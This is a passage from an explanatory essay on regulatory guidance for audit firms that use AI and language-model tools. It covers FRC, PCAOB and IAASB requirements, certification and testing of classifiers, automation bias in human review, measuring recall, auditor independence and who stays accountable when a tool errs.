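To reduce the risk of deficient output, the FRC proposes four groups of measures:

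- **Design.** The firm can split a hard task into simpler steps, require citations, or have a second model check the first.
- **Certification.** The firm evaluates the tool's inputs and structure, and tests its output.
- **Staff education and governance.** Auditors learn when and how to use the tool, and the firm may restrict them to approved prompts.
- **Human review and oversight.** People check the final output, or approve steps while the system is running.

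A firm can do less of one check if it does more of another. For example, it can review a tool's work less if the tool has done well in tests. But it needs some measure of the tool's performance to tell how much review it can safely drop.

#### Certifying a language model

The FRC expects a firm to certify a tool for a particular use. A model approved for summarising board minutes would need a separate certification to classify contracts, though some of the tests may serve for both. Firms usually can't inspect the data used to train a language model, so the FRC says testing its output may be more important than for other tools. It suggests testing ordinary cases, unusual cases, a diverse range of cases, and cases that target the model's known weaknesses.

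The FRC treats the number and seriousness of tolerable errors as a matter of professional judgement, mainly because tests of language models will often be qualitative. That reason is convincing for a summary of board minutes, where two reviewers may disagree about whether an omission matters, but much less so for a classifier. There is usually a right answer to whether a contract contains a refund term, so a firm can count the model's errors.

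In the FRC's contract example, a hypothetical firm first works out how much assurance it needs from the tool, given its other tests of revenue. It then compares the risk indicators with other ways of choosing a sample, adjusts for how accurately the model extracted and evaluated the clauses in testing, and sets the threshold for flagging a contract. The firm could hardly make that adjustment without measuring the model's errors in some form.

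The example also treats performance in testing as a good proxy for performance in use, because nobody routinely corrects the classification of individual contracts. The lack of correction removes one difference between testing and use, but the test result will still be misleading if the client's contracts differ from those tested, as the cancer registry found with its reports. The firm in the FRC's example reduces this risk by testing a diverse and representative range of contracts.

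The FRC also argues, reasonably, that a firm may be right to use a tool that sometimes makes mistakes if it leaves less risk of a missed misstatement than the alternatives. For example, a tool that finds 70% of risky contracts could be a clear improvement on a method that finds 40%. To justify a tool this way, a firm has to measure the old method too.

The FRC suggests recertifying a tool after a set period, an update that materially alters its performance, a new use, a performance problem, or a relevant change in standards or policy. Many firms used a narrower list in 2024. A performance problem prompts recertification only if someone notices it, which is unlikely if the problem is that the tool misses items it should flag.

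#### Human review and automation bias

In the FRC's examples, the amount of human review depends on the task. An auditor who uses a language model to summarise board minutes must still read the minutes. In the contract example, auditors only have to check that the tool's overall output fits what they know about the client and watch for signs that it has misclassified contracts. The model can also refer contracts to a person when its confidence is low, but this won't catch a clause it misreads with high confidence. The firm tests the referral process by including some deliberately ambiguous contracts.

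The FRC repeatedly tells firms in its guidance to warn reviewers about automation bias. Warnings alone probably do little to prevent it, since wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

More practically, the FRC suggests that reviewers form their own view of some or all of the material, for example by listing the risks they see and comparing their list with the tool's. The comparison shows reviewers where they differ from the tool and gives them a basis for disagreeing with it, although the experiment with pathologists suggests this may not be enough. Reviewers could also form their own view of a sample of contracts that the tool rated as low-risk.

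### Sharing a tool with the client

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published guidance on a different risk, that auditors may lose their independence by giving the companies they audit AI-derived insights or access to the technology. Wraight (2026), in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights*, reports that the guidance is non-authoritative and explains existing ethical requirements.

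The guidance describes four threats: taking on management's role, reviewing one's own work, self-interest, and becoming too familiar with management. For example, after an auditor's classifier finds duplicate payments, the company may ask to run it every month. If the company comes to rely on it to prevent duplicates, the auditor will later have to judge a control built on the auditor's own tool. An auditor who recommended the classifier may also find it awkward to report that it missed half the duplicates.

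A self-interest threat can also arise if the auditor appears to be showing off technology to win more work. Most ordinary communication raises no such problem. Auditors must already report significant findings and weaknesses in controls, and the FRC doesn't treat this reporting as a threat to independence. It also doesn't expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight.

### The American rules

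The US has binding rules about some uses of audit software. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) changed two auditing standards to address "technology-assisted analysis", which covers using software to analyse electronic information. The changes apply to audits of financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so many auditors are now applying them for the first time.

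The amendments don't address matters specific to AI, or how a firm should decide whether a tool is suitable. They do cover tests of details, which examine items such as individual sales or payments. If an auditor identifies items for further investigation in such a test, she must determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. She may sometimes investigate similar items as a group, for example if exchange rates explain all the differences between a set of invoices and payments.

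The amendments also restate that an auditor who tests specific items must determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, she must do further work on them.

This comes close to requiring an estimate of recall. Suppose an auditor uses a classifier to select 300 of 20,000 sales, finds $4 million of misstatement, and has the company correct it. Remaining misstatement above $3 million would be material. If the classifier catches 80% of misstatement by value, about $1 million is left in the other 19,700 sales. If it catches 50%, about $4 million is left. The auditor can't tell which is true from the 300 sales she tested. She needs either a reliable estimate of the classifier's recall or other evidence about the untested sales, such as a sample of them.

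The PCAOB doesn't say how to make that judgement. During the consultation, some commenters asked whether an auditor would have enough evidence if software examined every transaction and found nothing to investigate. The PCAOB replied that it depends on the circumstances. For example, it said an auditor who has matched a company's invoices to its shipping records might still have to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts from outside the company.

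Under another amendment, an auditor may use one procedure for more than one purpose, such as identifying risks and gathering evidence about them, only if it achieves each purpose. A classifier that sorts customers by risk may help an auditor plan the audit, but its scores don't prove that the sales to low-risk customers took place.

The PCAOB addresses the suitability of tools in a separate quality control standard for firms, QC 1000, which includes responsibilities for technology. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). But the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has outlined plans to revamp both the standard and the inspection programme, so the requirements may soon change (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

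Logothetis also thinks AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*. His opinions don't bind firms. Bacudo (2026) reports, in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, that the American Institute of CPAs, a professional body, warns in a practice aid for auditors that AI can distort evidence and judgement unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism.

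### International standards and ethics

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards on which the UK's are based. ISQM 1 covers quality management across a firm, and ISA 220 (Revised) covers it on a single audit. In November 2026 the IAASB began publishing its *Technology Quality Management Guide Series* on applying both standards to AI tools. The guides are non-authoritative and add no requirements.

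The first guide explains what an AI tool is, who is responsible for its quality, and how to assess the risks. The guide on what a firm should do before deployment, which is the most relevant to testing, is due in January or February 2027. Guides on using and overseeing tools during an audit, and on monitoring them afterwards, should follow by August. Many firms will therefore have deployed their tools before the international guidance on approving them appears.

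Accountants also have ethical duties when they rely on a tool. ACCA's *AI related risks in audit* describes a statement from the CCAB, a joint committee of accountancy bodies, that applies the profession's fundamental ethical principles to AI. In one example, a firm faces a self-interest threat because it relies on a tool to cut costs at the expense of quality. A firm that uses a system it helped to design faces a self-review threat, because it may be reluctant to find fault with its own work.

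The CCAB also advises accountants to validate all inputs and outputs. For an auditor with 100,000 journal entries, checking every classification by hand would make the classifier pointless. The sensible reading is to check the input data, follow up the flagged entries and check a sample of the rest.

### Should a measured error rate be compulsory?

Neither the FRC's guidance nor the PCAOB's amendments require a firm to measure a classifier's error rate before using it, and the IAASB's guides can't create such a requirement. A firm must be able to justify its confidence in a tool, but can try to do so with code reviews, a pilot and a vendor's assurance report.

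A compulsory pass mark for classifiers would be a mistake, because the recall a firm needs depends on how much other testing it does. It would also give firms an incentive to choose easy tests.

Regulators could avoid the first problem by requiring firms to measure and record recall, without setting a minimum. Auditors already choose a confidence level when they sample, say, 60 invoices, so it would be odd to have no such figure for a classifier that sorts every invoice.

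The cost of testing is a stronger objection, especially for small firms. A rule could allow for this by letting a firm record that it doesn't know a tool's recall, provided it then doesn't use the tool to reduce other testing. Firms that do test could still choose easy test items, so they would also have to record how they chose them.

### Inspections and accountability

The PCAOB reports that inspectors have found cases where auditors using technology-assisted analysis broke its standards when they evaluated information from the company or items the analysis had identified. Its account doesn't name the firms. An investor advisory group had also raised concerns that auditors who use such analysis might rely too much on data from the company.

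These cases concern the data used in the analysis and how auditors followed up on the results. The PCAOB doesn't describe a case in which inspectors measured what a tool had missed. Misses would be much harder to inspect, because the audit file records no decision about an unflagged entry. The inspector would have to test the unflagged entries or ask the firm for its recall figures.

UK inspections do not yet reflect auditors' current use of AI, according to DataSnipper. Inspectors review audits about a year afterwards, and most early generative AI helped with productivity rather than audit procedures. A lack of findings so far is therefore weak evidence that auditors use the newer tools well.

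People remain responsible for an audit even when a tool makes mistakes. PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI* quotes Mark Babington, the FRC's head of regulatory standards, as saying that firms and "Responsible Individuals", the people authorised to sign audit reports, are accountable for audit quality. ICAS's *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* likewise says that ultimate responsibility always rests with the human auditor. A firm therefore can't pass that responsibility to the vendor of a tool it buys, nor can an auditor pass it to the firm's technical team, even if the tool is approved.

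The person who signs the audit report is responsible for an audit that may depend on a classifier's recall, but another team chose the tool, tested it and keeps the test results. If she plans to leave 98,955 entries unchecked because the classifier didn't flag them, she should ask that team for the results before she signs.
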